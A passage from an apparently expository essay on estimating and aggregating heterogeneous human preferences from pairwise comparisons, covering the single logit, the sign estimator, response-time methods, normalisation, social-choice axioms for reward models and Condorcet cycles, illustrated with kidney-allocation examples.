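Aouad and colleagues show that a single logit can find the direction of the average preference vector even when people differ. It does so if feature differences are independent and equally variable and if, among people with the same component along the average vector, deviations at right angles to it are symmetric. The symmetry condition fails, for example, when half the people have weights of (2, −1) and the other half have weights of (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), which puts no weight on the second feature, but the single logit gives that feature 0.23 times the weight of the first, so its direction is 13°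 off.

### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures a method's shortfall in average utility by its distortion, which is the highest average utility that any option offers divided by the average utility of the option the method picks, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks the first of two options with probability P(k × utility gap), where k measures how consistently people choose.

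When each person answers once, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

once there are many options. The proof uses a population with one special option. A small minority gives it a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the majority gives it 0 and everything else a tiny positive utility. With k = 5 and a majority utility of 0.01, a minority of 2.5% makes every comparison split exactly evenly. The special option has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data would look identical if a different option were the special one. No method can do better than guess.

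The square of the same expression is an upper limit on the distortion of the Borda score, and hence of a single logit.

| k | How often someone with the largest possible gap picks the better option | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for a single logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large k, the single logit's worst case is at least about k, twice the lowest worst case any rule can achieve. A rule called maximal lotteries achieves that minimum. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival wins more than half of its comparisons against the pick.

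In language-model training, the new model usually has to stay close to a reference model, and the single logit can then do much worse. Suppose most comparisons involve a response c that the reference model hardly ever produces. The fit scores two other responses, a and b, mainly by how each does against c, and the new model must choose between a and b. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which it chooses the one whose average utility is lower by a factor that grows exponentially with k. If the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently, the loss has no upper limit. With Nash learning from human feedback, which adapts maximal lotteries to this setting, the loss stays within the limit in the third column.

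These are worst cases that place no restrictions on utilities. If utility is linear, comparisons between similar alternatives still identify the average preference vector, although a single logit fitted to all the pairs may not recover it.

### A good fit does not help

Checking whether a single logit fits the pooled data might reveal the problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that win probabilities follow a single logit exactly when they could have come from a dataset in which each winning response was drawn from one distribution and each losing response, independently, from another. Each response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The condition is doubtful when, for example, someone made each winning response by editing the losing one.

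When the condition fails, the fit converges to the single logit closest to the true win probabilities, giving more weight to frequently compared pairs. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, increasing the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in win probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when a single logit was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was not. They acknowledge that the condition may be hard to test on data as complex as written responses.

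Even a perfect fit doesn't show that a model estimates average utility correctly. In the worst-case population of Gölz and colleagues, people split evenly between the options in every pair, so a single logit that gives every option the same score fits perfectly but fails to identify the best one.

### Using what is known about the respondents

Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average utility cannot be learned from anonymous answers in general, and then ask how much extra information would be enough. Their cheapest remedy requires two answers from the same person. It adds a correction to the logit formula:

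pooled win probability ≈ P(m) + ½ P″(m) × V,

where m is the average utility gap, V is the variance of the gap across people and P″ is the curvature of the logit curve. Paired answers make it possible to estimate V. For the 70/30 population, the uncorrected formula gives 0.450 and the corrected one 0.492, while the true value is 0.526. The correction covers a little over half of the error, but it still predicts that the wrong option wins the pooled majority.

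A more demanding remedy is to ask one person of each type every question and keep only the unanimous answers. If a person's utility for the first option exceeds their utility for the second by d, their odds of picking the first are e^d. With n types, the odds that everyone picks the first option rather than the second are therefore e raised to the sum of these gaps, which is n times the average gap. If the types are equally common, a logit fitted to the unanimous answers recovers the average exactly.

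This approach wastes most answers. The 70/30 population can be represented as ten equally common types, seven with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of −3. All ten would agree on about one question in 10,000. When they did, they would pick the second option 88% of the time, which correctly implies an average gap of −0.2.

Shirali and colleagues prove that methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss function for such a method that finds the right answer with unlimited data must ignore every question on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the models avoids the waste, but it requires knowing or estimating the types.

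They tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The trained model's preference matched the average reward on more of the test pairs, rising from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. To build the training data, they resampled the three types' answers to each question until all three agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded answers.

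### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a method that uses one anonymous answer per person and keeps every answer. It replaces the single logit's loss function with a count of wrong predictions. Let y be +1 if the person picked the first option and −1 otherwise. The sign estimator is the direction θ that maximises the average of

y × sign(x·θ).

This is the direction that predicts the most answers correctly, regardless of how confident the predictions are.

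The method works if people's coefficient vectors are spread symmetrically around their average, meaning a deviation ε is as common as −ε. To prove this, consider a pair whose average utility gap is t. A person's own gap is t + e, where e is symmetric around zero, so the pooled win probability is g(t) = E[P(t + e)].

1. If t = 0, then g = ½, because e and −e are equally likely and P(e) + P(−e) = 1.
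2. P is an increasing function, so g is too.
3. The pooled win probability is therefore above one half exactly when t is positive.

Under symmetry, the option with higher average utility always wins the pooled majority, so pooled majorities cannot form cycles. The best prediction for any answer is the pooled majority's choice, and the average vector predicts that choice for every pair. No vector pointing in a different direction predicts as well if the feature differences vary continuously and include small differences in every direction.

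In the population split between (2, −1) and (0, 1), the majority of pooled choices favour whichever option has more of the first feature. The sign estimator recovers the direction (1, 0), while the single logit is off by 13°.

Normally distributed coefficients are symmetric whatever their correlations, so the method covers the most common mixed logit model. A population of two types has a symmetric distribution of coefficients only if each type makes up half of it, and lognormal coefficients are not symmetric.

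The sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. The rate is slower because turning θ away from the true direction by a small angle α changes the predictions for only a fraction of pairs proportional to α. Those pairs are nearly tied, so the expected loss rises by only about α². With n answers, the random error in comparing the two directions is about √(α/n), which is smaller than α² only when α is larger than about n^(−1/3). The estimator still converges much faster than methods that estimate the whole mixing distribution without assuming a shape, and those methods converge more slowly as the number of features grows.

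The number of wrong predictions changes in jumps, so ordinary training methods, which follow slopes, cannot minimise it, and finding the exact minimum can take impractically long. Aouad and colleagues replace sign(z) with the smooth curve 2P(λz) − 1, which approaches a step as λ grows, and adjust λ during training. Substituting the logistic loss, the usual way to simplify such a problem, would mean fitting a single logit again.

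### A test on simulated people

To test the method, Aouad and colleagues used 200 personas, each consisting of a real American's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's answers and asked how likely that persona was to prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a vector of 2,880 coefficients to each persona, treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth, and simulated new choices from the fitted vectors.

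With 200,000 simulated answers, the single logit's estimated direction was about 63° from the true average preference, compared with about 41° for the sign estimator. The single logit disagreed with the true average on 12–13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. For a ranking, the share of pairs reversed matters more than the angle. If feature differences pointed equally in all directions, an error of 63° would reverse 35% of pairs rather than 12–13%, so much of the angular error must lie in directions in which real responses hardly differ.

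Aouad and colleagues also increased the variance of the personas' vectors twelvefold. The single logit then differed from the true average on 18.2% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 11.2%.

They also tried expectation-maximisation, which takes into account that several answers came from the same person. With two types it did better than the single logit, but with three or five it did worse than with two, and the sign estimator did better than all three versions. However, each simulated person gave only five answers, which is very little data for sorting people into types when there are thousands of coefficients. The result is therefore weak evidence about a survey like the kidney study, with 28 answers per person and three features.

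The personas are a language model's imitations of survey respondents, and no human judged the pairs. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that language models can predict such respondents' answers to other survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but choosing between chatbot responses is a different task. On average, two randomly chosen personas differed by only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given response. The researchers did not make the personas symmetric, so the experiment is some evidence that mild asymmetry does little harm.

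### When the spread is not symmetric

The sign estimator can get the average preference wrong when preferences are strongly asymmetric. In the 70/30 population, the first option wins the pooled majority at a feature difference of 1, even though its average utility is lower. Given only that pair, the sign estimator picks the first option, as the single logit does. Even if the smaller group had a utility gap of −100, which would make the average gap −29.3, the first option would still win 51% of the time.

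Varying the feature difference does not necessarily help. Suppose again that the difference is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled majority follows average utility only for differences smaller than about 0.7, or roughly half the pairs. But the votes on those pairs are nearly tied, while larger differences produce clearer majorities for the option with lower average utility. The sign estimator minimises the total number of mistakes, so it returns the wrong sign.

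An analyst can therefore check the assumptions of symmetry and linear utility by fitting the sign estimator separately to close pairs and distant pairs. If both assumptions hold, the two sets imply the same direction, so a clear difference between the results would be evidence against the assumptions. The check requires a lot of data because close comparisons always do.

### Response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop the symmetry assumption and instead record how long each answer takes. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average speed v equal to their utility gap. They pick the first option when the evidence reaches a threshold b and the second when it reaches −b. The probability of picking the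 first option is

1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

so with b = ½ the choices follow the ordinary logit.

The evidence reaches a threshold sooner when the gap is large. With b = ½, the average decision takes 0.25 units of time for a gap of 0, 0.23 for a gap of 1 and 0.15 for a gap of 3, in either direction. A choice shows which option the person prefers, and its speed gives some indication of how strongly. In the 70/30 population, the people who favour the second option would tend to answer faster, which can't be seen from pooled choices alone.

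Echenique and colleagues turn each timed answer into an estimate of that person's utility gap between the two options. The estimate is positive if the person picked the first option and negative otherwise, and its size is a weight that depends on the response time. They derive the only smooth weight function that makes the estimate correct on average for any utility gap. For b = ½, the weight is 8 for an answer after 0.05 units of time, 3 after 0.1, 0.3 after 0.25 and less than 0.01 after 0.5. The estimates are very noisy individually, but averaging them over many people gives the average gap. When options have features, regressing the estimates on the feature differences gives the population-average preference vector. With unlimited data the distortion is 1, which means no loss.

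The threshold b is usually unknown, but it can be estimated from the fastest answers. Even someone with a strong preference needs time to reach the threshold, so the higher it is, the rarer very fast answers are. The method averages e^(−λT) over all response times T, with λ large enough that slow answers contribute almost nothing. Comparing the averages at λ and 4λ gives an estimate of b that converges to the true value.

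The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues show that if cautious people have higher thresholds, the estimated threshold converges to the lowest in the population. Someone with twice that threshold and no strong preference would take about four times as long to answer. Most of their answers would get almost no weight, because the method would treat slowness caused by caution as a sign of indifference. Estimating separate thresholds for observable groups, such as people using different survey interfaces, solves only part of the problem.

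Another difficulty is that response times include the time spent understanding the options. A constant delay makes the basic threshold estimate grow without limit as the data increase. Echenique and colleagues correct for this by comparing three values of λ, but they leave for future work delays that vary from person to person. When people compare chatbot responses of several paragraphs, reading could easily take longer than deciding.

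In simulations that followed the drift-diffusion model, the error of the response-time method kept falling as the data grew, while the error of a single logit levelled off. The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the vectors fitted to each person's choices. With 5,000 answers, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998 (an angle of roughly 4°), compared with 0.993–0.994 (roughly 6–7°) for the single logit. The improvement is real but small, because the problem had two features and the single logit was already nearly right. Standard datasets for language-model training do not yet include response times, so the method has not been tested on the data it was designed for.

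### What each method requires

The table compares methods for finding the direction of the average vector, including those from earlier sections. The last column gives each method's outcome for the 70/30 population with unlimited data.

| Method | Data | Main assumptions | 70/30 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logit | One answer per person | Everyone has the same vector, or differences happen to cancel out | Wrong |
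| Sign estimator | One answer per person, with continuously varying features | Linear utility and symmetric differences between people | Wrong |
| Close comparisons only | One answer per person about very similar options | Linear utility | Right |
| Response times | One timed answer per person | Drift-diffusion model with a common threshold | Right |
| Unanimous answers | An answer from every type to every question | Known and equally common types | Right, but uses one question in 10,000 |
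| Repeated comparisons, as in Aiyer and Shao | Several answers per person about the same pair | Stable preferences and a fresh decision each time | Right with eight or more answers each |
| Mixed logit | Several answers per person about different pairs | A suitable shape for the mixing distribution | Right with a two-type model |

All of these methods also assume that people answer with equal noise.

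For a survey that records who gave each answer, a mixed logit is usually the better choice because it also estimates how many people would disagree with a given ranking. The sign estimator is most useful for large anonymous datasets, where it requires only a change of loss function and no new data. For new surveys, recording response times takes almost no extra effort.

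## Turning the estimates into one ranking

An estimated mixing distribution is enough to rank the options by any of the rules introduced at the start. The analyst draws perhaps 10,000 coefficient vectors from it, treats each one as a simulated person, and computes that person's utility for every option. Averaging these utilities for each option gives the ranking by average utility. To find the latent majority in a pair, the analyst counts how many simulated people have a higher utility for the first option. Averaging their logit probabilities instead gives the pooled win probability, and therefore the pooled majority. An option's Borda score is its average pooled win probability against the other options. A latent class model requires no random draws, because the analyst can weight each type by its share.

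### Four rules and four winners

Suppose a latent class model has three types, whose coefficient vectors imply these utilities for four new patients.

| Type | Share | Patient E | Patient F | Patient G | Patient H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

There is no cycle in the latent or the pooled majorities, but each rule puts a different patient first.

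| Rule | Ranking | Figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent majority | E, F, G, H | 65% of people favour E over F, 55% favour E over G, and 90% favour E over H |
| Pooled majority | F, G, E, H | F wins 59% of answers against E, 52% against G and 84% against H |
| Borda score | G, F, E, H | G scores 65.7%, F 65.0%, E 50.0% and H 19.3% |
| Average utility | H, G, F, E | H averages 4.0, G 3.5, F 2.8 and E 2.1 |

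The latent majority ranking depends on how many people prefer each option in a pair. Type 1 is more than half of the population, so its order decides every pair, however slight its preferences are.

The pooled majority counts answers, so people who waver have less influence. People of type 1 pick E over F only 55% of the time, while people of type 2 pick F 98% of the time, so F gets most of the answers even though 65% of people favour E.

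The Borda score also counts answers, but adds them up over all rivals. G narrowly loses to F but ranks ahead of it overall, because G wins 67% of answers against E and F wins only 59%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptability more than depth of support, and discusses its sensitivity to near-copies. In the example, adding three patients almost identical to H, who is last, would move F above G, because F does slightly better than G against H. A remedy by Procaccia and colleagues gives less weight to options in crowded regions of the feature space, but the analyst then has to decide how to measure closeness.

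Average utility depends on how large the utilities are. H comes first because a tenth of the population gives it a utility of 40, which outweighs everyone else's opposition.

The assumed shape of the mixing distribution can rule out most of these disagreements. Normal distributions are symmetric, so the option with higher average utility always wins both the latent and the pooled majority, and only the Borda ranking can differ. If an analyst fits independent or correlated normals and finds that these three rules agree, the agreement follows from the model and is not evidence about the population.

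### Harsanyi's argument for average utility

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many people cite in favour of adding up utilities. It is about lotteries, which give each outcome some probability, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory. That is, the person has a utility function and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.
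2. Society's preferences between lotteries also follow expected utility theory.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if everybody prefers one of them, society does too.

So society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato condenses several versions of the result into one. The first two premises are less technical than they sound. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* breaks expected utility theory down into conditions such as transitivity and independence. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same chance of a third prospect is added to both.

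An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose there are two people and three policies. The first policy gives them utilities of 1 and 0, the second gives them 0 and 1, and the third gives both 0.4. Tossing a coin between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss to the third policy. If society scores each outcome by its worst-off person, the first two policies score 0, and so does the coin toss between them. The third policy scores 0.4, so society chooses it even though both people prefer the coin toss. Adding the utilities instead gives the three policies 1, 1 and 0.8. The coin toss then scores 1 and ranks above the third policy, as both people prefer.

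One can reject the premises. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, many people think it is fairer to toss a coin than to simply give it to the first patient. Under expected utility theory, society cannot prefer the coin toss if it is indifferent between the two outcomes. A weighted sum also ignores how evenly utility is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies the utilities ranks the first option higher.

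More seriously, the utilities in a mixed logit are not the ones in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's utilities describe which risks a person would accept, while logit utilities describe how consistently the person chooses between outcomes that are certain. If a respondent's logit utilities for three patients are 0, 1 and 2, it does not follow that the respondent would be indifferent between the middle patient and a coin toss between the other two.

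Even with utilities measured from gambles, the theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten changes neither that person's preferences nor society's. To say that everyone's weight should be equal, one therefore has to know what makes a unit of utility the same size for two people. Amartya Sen and others raised a related objection to treating the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, which is that a function that predicts choices between gambles need not measure well-being.

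Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that comparing well-being between people is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. But a fitted logit does not supply these comparisons, because the scale of its coefficients mixes strength of feeling with consistency of choice.

### How normalisation changes the ranking

Suppose that 40% of people have a coefficient of +3 on some feature and 60% have −1. The average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6, so a ranking by average utility favours options with more of the feature. If the analyst first rescales each person's coefficient vector to length one, the coefficients become +1 and −1. The average is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the ranking reverses.

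The right result depends on why the first group's coefficient is three times as large. If its members care three times as much, the result is +0.6. If they care equally but answer with a third of the noise, it is −0.2. The ranking changes when they care 1.5 times as much as the others. An analyst can report this break-even value and let readers judge whether the true ratio is probably higher or lower.

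Differences in scale are harmless when they are unrelated to what people want. If careful and careless respondents have the same mix of opinions, rescaling everyone to length one changes the length of the average vector but not its direction. It is worth checking whether people on one side of a disagreement have larger coefficients than people on the other. They do in the example, so normalisation matters there.

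No method of normalising is neutral. Rescaling vectors to length one or weights to sum to one makes the results depend on the features' units when there is more than one feature. Expressing utility in life-years avoids this problem but gives enormous influence to people who hardly care about life-years, because they would trade many life-years for a small change in something else.

A third method sets each person's least favoured option to 0 and their favourite to 1. The resulting ranking does not depend on units, but it does depend on which options are available. For the four patients, the method gives F an average of 0.85, G 0.80, E 0.64 and H 0.10, so H moves from first to last. If H leaves the waiting list, type 1's utilities for the remaining patients differ by only 0.3, which the method stretches to the full range from 0 to 1. E then averages 0.60, F 0.53 and G 0.38, so removing the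 lowest-ranked patient moves E from third to first.

Analysts can respond to the problem of comparing people by treating normalisation as a decision about how much say each person should have, rather than as a measurement. Giving everyone the same range is then like giving everyone one vote. Analysts can also look for evidence outside the choices, such as response times or direct questions about how important the decision is to the respondent, although people may use importance scales differently. Using latent majorities avoids the problem because they need only each person's ranking, but they ignore strength of feeling.

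If the choice of normalisation doesn't change the order of two options, the analyst doesn't need to settle on one for that pair. If it does, the analyst should publish both rankings and say which normalisation produces each.

### What a minority gets from an average

Giving everyone a vector of the same length does not give every group a proportional share of the decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton studied this problem in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) in connection with the Moral Machine, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed estimating a preference vector for each participant and averaging the vectors.

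Feffer and colleagues consider a population with two groups. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, of length one, and the minority makes up a share α of the population, which is less than half. The differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors then disagree about a fraction of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, and the minority wins a share of the disputed pairs equal to

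(angle between the majority's vector and the average) / (angle between the two groups' vectors).

For a minority of 30%, this share is 29.6% when the groups' vectors are 30° apart, 25.8% when they are 90° apart and 12.5% when they are 150° apart. The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most.

This happens because decisions depend on the angle of the average vector. Its tip lies on the straight line between the tips of the two groups' vectors, 30% of the way from the majority's to the minority's, and moving along that line changes the angle slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle. When the groups are almost opposed, the minority's vector mostly cancels part of the majority's and hardly turns it, and when they are exactly opposed, the minority wins no decisions.

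The minority does worse if people misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues let each group report any vector of length one. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly in the majority's true direction. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 25° for a minority of 30%.

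Suppose the groups' true vectors are 90° apart. The minority exerts its greatest pull by reporting a vector at right angles to the majority's true one. The majority cancels that pull by reporting a vector tilted 25° the other way. Neither group can then gain by changing its report, and the majority wins every disputed decision. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins them all whenever such a stable pair of reports exists. For a 30% minority, one exists if the true vectors are less than about 155° apart. Beyond that angle, at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

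The model lets groups report vectors directly. To misreport their vectors in a survey of pairwise choices, respondents would have to answer every question as if they had a different vector, and know roughly what others want. If the mixed logit is not normalised, they have an easier strategy, which is to answer with perfect consistency. This makes their estimated coefficients larger and gives them more influence on average utility.

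Feffer and colleagues also consider replacing the average with a median. Taking the median of each coefficient separately removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, does not generally prevent misreporting.

Another method picks one person at random and adopts that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority's preferences prevail with probability α. However, a single draw gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of making all the decisions, rather than 30% of the decisions. The method also ignores everyone except the person drawn, and Feffer and colleagues cite earlier objections that it leaves too much to chance in important decisions.

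### When one utility function overrules everybody

Language-model developers need a ranking that covers responses nobody has compared, so they often fit one reward function to everyone's answers and use it as the social ranking. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the case in which this function is a weighted sum of features, which they call linear social choice. They assume that each person ranks all the options without noise, using their own linear utility. A good method should then rank one option above another if everybody prefers it. If the majority preferences form a consistent order that some linear utility can produce, the method should also return that order.

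Ge and colleagues prove that minimising any of the usual convex losses, including the logistic loss of the single logit, can violate both requirements. Here is an example with four patients.

| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| J | 25 | 2 |
| K | 10 | 4 |
| L | 5 | 10 |
| M | 5.25 | 10.25 |

Two thirds of people care only about life-years, and one third care only about waiting. Everybody prefers M to L, since M is ahead on both features. But a single logit fitted to everyone's answers on all six pairs gives a weight of about 0.02 to each life-year and −0.06 to each year waited. This puts L above M and makes the weight on waiting negative, although nobody counts waiting as a drawback.

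This happens because of the other five pairs, which all split two to one. Matching those splits requires similar utility gaps between J and K and between K and L. J would gain 15 more life-years than K, while K would gain only five more than L but has waited six years less, so the two gaps can be similar only if a shorter wait raises utility. Reversing M and L adds almost nothing to the loss because they differ so little.

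Ranking by the population-average preference vector rules out this mistake. If every person's vector gives M a higher utility than L, so does any average of those vectors, with or without normalisation. This is a reason to estimate how preferences vary and then average them, instead of fitting one linear utility to the pooled answers.

Penalising only disagreements with the majority, and not with each person, satisfies the majority requirement. However, Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method that looks only at which option wins each majority can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences. Their own rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, adds the unanimous preferences as constraints. It works as follows:

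1. Give each option a Copeland score, which is the number of rivals it beats by majority.
2. Consider only rankings that a linear utility can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Put first the option with the highest Copeland score that can come first in such a ranking.
4. Fill the second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continue down the list.

In the example, this gives the ranking J, K, M, L. The rule meets both requirements, and an option that comes first stays first if someone moves it up in their own ranking. It can work from estimated majorities, so respondents do not have to rank every option. But unanimity becomes rare as the number of people grows, and under a mixed logit with normally distributed coefficients and unrestricted correlations, some people always disagree. The analyst would need a lower threshold, such as 99% agreement, for the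 constraint to have any effect.

Real data suggest that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) used data in which five people ranked four statements on each topic. A language model had written the statements for group deliberations. On samples of 500 topics, a linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own method temporarily lets each statement's score deviate from the linear formula, and penalises both these deviations and the linear part's mistakes. Its linear part reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively. However, they fitted and tested the models on the same rankings, with 768 features per statement, so the results do not show how either model would rank new statements.

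A more flexible utility function does not guarantee that the ranking respects unanimous preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. It also shows that a linear utility respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs outside the data, if at least two people have different preferences and the differences between compared options have the same length and point in all directions equally often.

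The proof starts from a utility vector that contradicts a unanimous preference. Rotating this vector, without changing its length, can bring it closer to every person's vector at once. When directions are uniform and lengths are equal, moving closer to a person's vector lowers that person's part of the loss, so the original vector cannot have been the best fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose reweighting the loss as a direction for research. The analyst would divide each feature difference by its length before computing the loss, then give more weight to comparisons in rare directions. They do not provide a weighting formula or a guarantee for finite samples. Equalising the lengths is not enough if the directions remain uneven, and both lengths and directions depend on the units of the features. Even with ideal data, the fit can contradict a consistent majority order. Hollender and Kraiczy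 question whether that is a fault, because with two groups the majority requirement makes the ranking jump from one group's preferences to the other's when the groups' shares cross 50%.

### How certain the ranking is

The parameters of a mixed logit come from a sample, so another sample could produce a different ranking. The analyst can estimate how often this would happen by redrawing the parameters:

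1. Draw a new set of parameters from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with their estimated covariance matrix. Alternatively, take a draw from the Bayesian posterior, or refit the model to a random resample of the respondents.
2. Recompute the ranking, using the same underlying random numbers for the simulated people each time.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and record how often each pair keeps its original order.

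Resampling should draw whole respondents rather than individual answers, because one person's answers are not independent of each other. The types in a latent class model may switch labels between resamples, but this does not affect the ranking.

Suppose the example with patients E to H came from 300 respondents and only the types' shares are uncertain. The table shows how often the most doubtful part of each winner's lead would still hold if the shares were redrawn.

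| Rule | Pair | Estimate | Redraws that keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent majority | E over G | 55% of people | 96% |
| Pooled majority | F over G | 52.3% of answers | 98% |
| Borda score | G over F | 65.7% against 65.0% | 73% |
| Average utility | H over G | 4.0 against 3.5 | 81% |

Average utility is less certain here because it depends on type 3, which has only about 30 people in the sample. If that type's true share were below 8.5%, G would overtake H. The pooled majority is the most certain, although its margin is small. Types 1 and 2, which make up 90% of the population, choose F over G with fairly similar probabilities (52% and 67%), so small shifts between them have little effect on the result. Type 3 almost never chooses F, but its share would have to rise from 10% to about 14% to reverse the order, assuming the other two types stayed in the same proportion to each other.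 These percentages are optimistic, since in practice the coefficients are uncertain too.

The covariance matrix in step 1 affects how often the ranking holds across redraws. In the earlier example with mean weights of 0.12 per life-year and 0.2 per year waited, patient A leads B by 0.4 in average utility. If the standard errors of these means are 0.02 and 0.05 and the errors are independent, A stays ahead in 92% of redraws. With a correlation of 0.8, the errors largely cancel and A stays ahead in 99.9%.

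The 92% is different from the share of people who favour A, which was 73% with independent normal weights. A larger survey would move the 92% towards 100%, but more than a quarter of people would still not favour A.

In a long list of options, many neighbouring pairs will swap places in a large fraction of redraws. The analyst can publish a range of ranks for each option, or group options whose order is too uncertain to report. Redrawing the parameters does not account for errors in the assumed shape of the mixing distribution or for the choice of normalisation, so the analyst has to repeat the redraws under each plausible alternative.

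## Testing whether a majority ranking exists

Some populations have no majority ranking, because their majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Suppose three new patients, again called A, B and C, have scores from 0 to 2 on three features. The population has three types of people, and each type cares about only one feature, which it gives a weight of 1.

| Patient | Medical benefit | Time waited | Dependants |
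|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each column therefore lists one type's utilities. The benefit type ranks the patients A, B, C, the waiting type ranks them B, C, A, and the dependants type ranks them C, A, B.

The benefit and dependants types both favour A over B by 1 unit of utility and pick A 73.1% of the time. The waiting type favours B by 2 units and picks A 11.9% of the time. With equal shares of each type, the pooled win probability of A over B is (0.731 + 0.119 + 0.731)/3 = 0.527. The same calculation gives 0.527 for B over C and for C over A, so the pooled majorities form a cycle. The latent majorities form the same cycle, with two thirds of people on the winning side of each pair. All three patients have an average utility of 1.

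Small changes in the shares break the tie in average utility, in different ways, but leave the cycle in place.

| Shares of the benefit, waiting and dependants types | Average utility of A, B, C | Ranking by average utility | Pooled: A over B, B over C, C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36%, 32%, 32% | 1.04, 1.00, 0.96 | A, B, C | 53.5%, 53.5%, 51.1% |
| 32%, 36%, 32% | 0.96, 1.04, 1.00 | B, C, A | 51.1%, 53.5%, 53.5% |
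| 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.10, 1.00, 0.90 | A, B, C | 54.8%, 54.8%, 48.6% |

If 4% of the population moves from the benefit type to the waiting type, A drops from first to last in the ranking by average utility, but majorities still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

To find when the cycle occurs, let s be the share of the waiting type, the only type that prefers B to A. The latent majority favours A if s is below 50%. The pooled win probability of A is 0.731 − 0.612s, which is above one half if s is below 0.231/0.612, or about 37.8%. The other two pairs give the same limits for the other two types. The latent majorities therefore cycle when every type's share is below 50%, and the pooled majorities cycle when every share is below 37.8%. Shares of 40%, 30% and 30% produce a latent cycle but not a pooled one. Of all the ways to divide a population among these three types, 25% produce a latent cycle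 and 1.8% a pooled one.

The 37.8% threshold depends on how consistently people answer. Doubling every coefficient raises it to 44%, and it approaches 50% as the noise disappears. As noise increases, it falls towards one third, where a cycle becomes impossible because three shares cannot all be below one third. When choices are very noisy, their probabilities are nearly linear in utility, so the pooled majority follows average utility.

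A pooled cycle can also occur without a latent one. In the earlier 70/30 population, with coefficients of 1 and −3, the smaller group's preference wins when two options have close feature values, and the larger group's wins when the values are far apart. For three options with feature values 0, 0.5 and 1, the latent majority order is the larger group's order, so there is no latent cycle. But in the pooled answers, the option at 0 beats the one at 0.5 with 51.0%, the one at 0.5 beats the one at 1 with 51.0%, and the one at 1 beats the one at 0 with 52.6%.

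### How the choice of pairs can decide the ranking

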